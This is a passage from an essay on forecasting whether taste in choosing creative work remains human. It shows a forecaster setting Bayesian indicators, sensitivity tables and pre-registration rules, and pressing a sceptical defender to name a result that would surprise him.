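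Multiplying the two ratios would count some evidence twice, because a model that chooses well probably also writes well. To correct roughly for this, she takes the square root of the ratio for the less direct indicator of each reading. She decides in advance that these are the fiction, headline and music indicators. The square root of 2.3 is about 1.5, so her odds become 2.7 × 1.5, or about 4.1, and her probability is 0.80.

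The table compares two sets of results. In one, every indicator favours the claim. In the other, AI does well on all four tests, but editors keep their jobs and few people listen to AI music.

| Reading | Belief if every result favours the claim | Belief if AI wins the tests but the market does not change |
|---|---|---|
| Blind preference | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Expert choice | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Paid selection | 0.58 | 0.58 |

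She does not average the rows. After the second set of results, one commentator could truthfully write that machines now choose as well as people, and another that people still have the jobs. If both called their subject "taste", they would seem to disagree.

The result also depends on the starting point. A defender who began at 0.8 on both blind preference and expert choice would end at 0.43 and 0.47, respectively, after the second set, no longer confident but not yet forced to accept the rival.

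Next she varies the probability she trusts least. For expert choice, this is the 0.20 chance that a model will match the researchers on proposals even if experts still choose better. A model might do so by learning which techniques these researchers like, without being able to recognise good research. If AI wins both tests, her belief in expert choice is 0.18. Changing the 0.20 to 0.10 would lower that belief to 0.10, and changing it to 0.50 would raise it to 0.35. Her belief would reach 0.50 only if she raised the 0.20 to about 0.92, so her conclusion holds.

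The paid selection indicator fails the same check. Editors also proofread, check facts and rewrite, and AI could take over much of that work while people still decided what to publish. Even if the claim is true, the chance of a large fall in editing jobs could then be 0.6, instead of the 0.25 she took from past swings.

| Chance of a large fall if the claim holds | Belief if editors' jobs fall below the threshold | Belief if they do not |
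|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

A fall in editing jobs counts against the claim in the first two rows and for it in the last. She cannot tell which row is right, so she drops the indicator even though its source is official. The music share stays below 5 percent in every cell. That indicator alone could lower her belief in paid selection to 0.20 but could raise it only to 0.54.

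A better indicator would measure directly whether people make the selections. For example, she could ask 50 magazines each January whether a person reads every story before the magazine rejects it, and set a threshold once she has the first year's answers. Until then, she should tell her readers that she has almost no way to confirm paid selection.

### Registering and maintaining the set

She pre-registers the set, with the final table, the square-root rule and saved copies of her sources. She also has to settle details that the table leaves open. The "strongest available model" is the model that ranks first in a named independent ranking on the day a test begins. She draws the editors by lot from people who have worked for at least five years at magazines that pay their writers. Before posting the plan, she has a believer in the claim and a doubter check it for loopholes.

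She updates her belief once for each indicator, on the day its result appears or its deadline passes. If nobody runs a test by its deadline, the result is void and her belief stays the same. She may revise a probability only before she knows the result, and she leaves the old figure visible.

If a company or industry body adopts a policy that determines an indicator's result, as happened with the Australian charts, the indicator is void from that date, but earlier results still stand. For instance, if Apple began to hide AI tracks, their low share of plays would no longer count in favour of the claim.

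The research-proposal test ends when a model scores above 85 percent or someone finds the test's answers in a model's training data. At the end of 2028 she publishes every result, including the void ones, and registers a new set of indicators for the remaining years.

### The defender who rejects every version

A defender of the claim may object that none of these indicators measures what he means. He may say that blind readers are not judges, that clicks are not taste, and that a magazine's staffing has nothing to do with either. He is partly right, since every indicator in the set is a proxy, and he can also reject any new proxy the forecaster offers in reply.

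She can instead ask him to name a result that would surprise him. He doesn't have to accept her definition of taste or offer his own. Suppose he says he would be surprised if critics admired the selection of works in a gallery's autumn exhibition without knowing that an AI had chosen them. She then asks for a date and a probability. He might say there is a 5 percent chance of this by the end of 2030, while she would say 40 percent.

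They now have an indicator that he chose. If it happens, the result favours her view by 0.40 / 0.05, or 8 to 1. If it doesn't, it favours his by 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6 to 1. They still have to agree on which gallery, which critics and what counts as admiring, but they no longer dispute that a test is possible.

Some people find the question hard to answer from scratch. She can offer two events and ask which would surprise him more, or let him send his answer to someone they both trust, to be opened later. He may also need a few days.

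If he still says that nothing would surprise him, every event is equally probable under his claim and its rival, so the forecaster leaves his claim out of her forecast. His refusal is not evidence that machines have taste or will acquire it. He may be defining a word or stating a value, such as that people should keep choosing. He may also not be making a claim at all. The investor Hunter Walk told Axios that many people who talk about taste are just trying to signal that they are hip.

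Someone who claims that taste remains human may refuse to count it against him if editors lose their jobs and readers stop preferring their choices. He then cannot cite it in his favour if editors keep their jobs and readers go on preferring their choices.

His decisions may also show that he does expect something. A publisher who hires ten more editors because "taste remains human" is relying on paid selection, however he defines taste. The forecaster can ask what would make him stop hiring and use the answer as an indicator.
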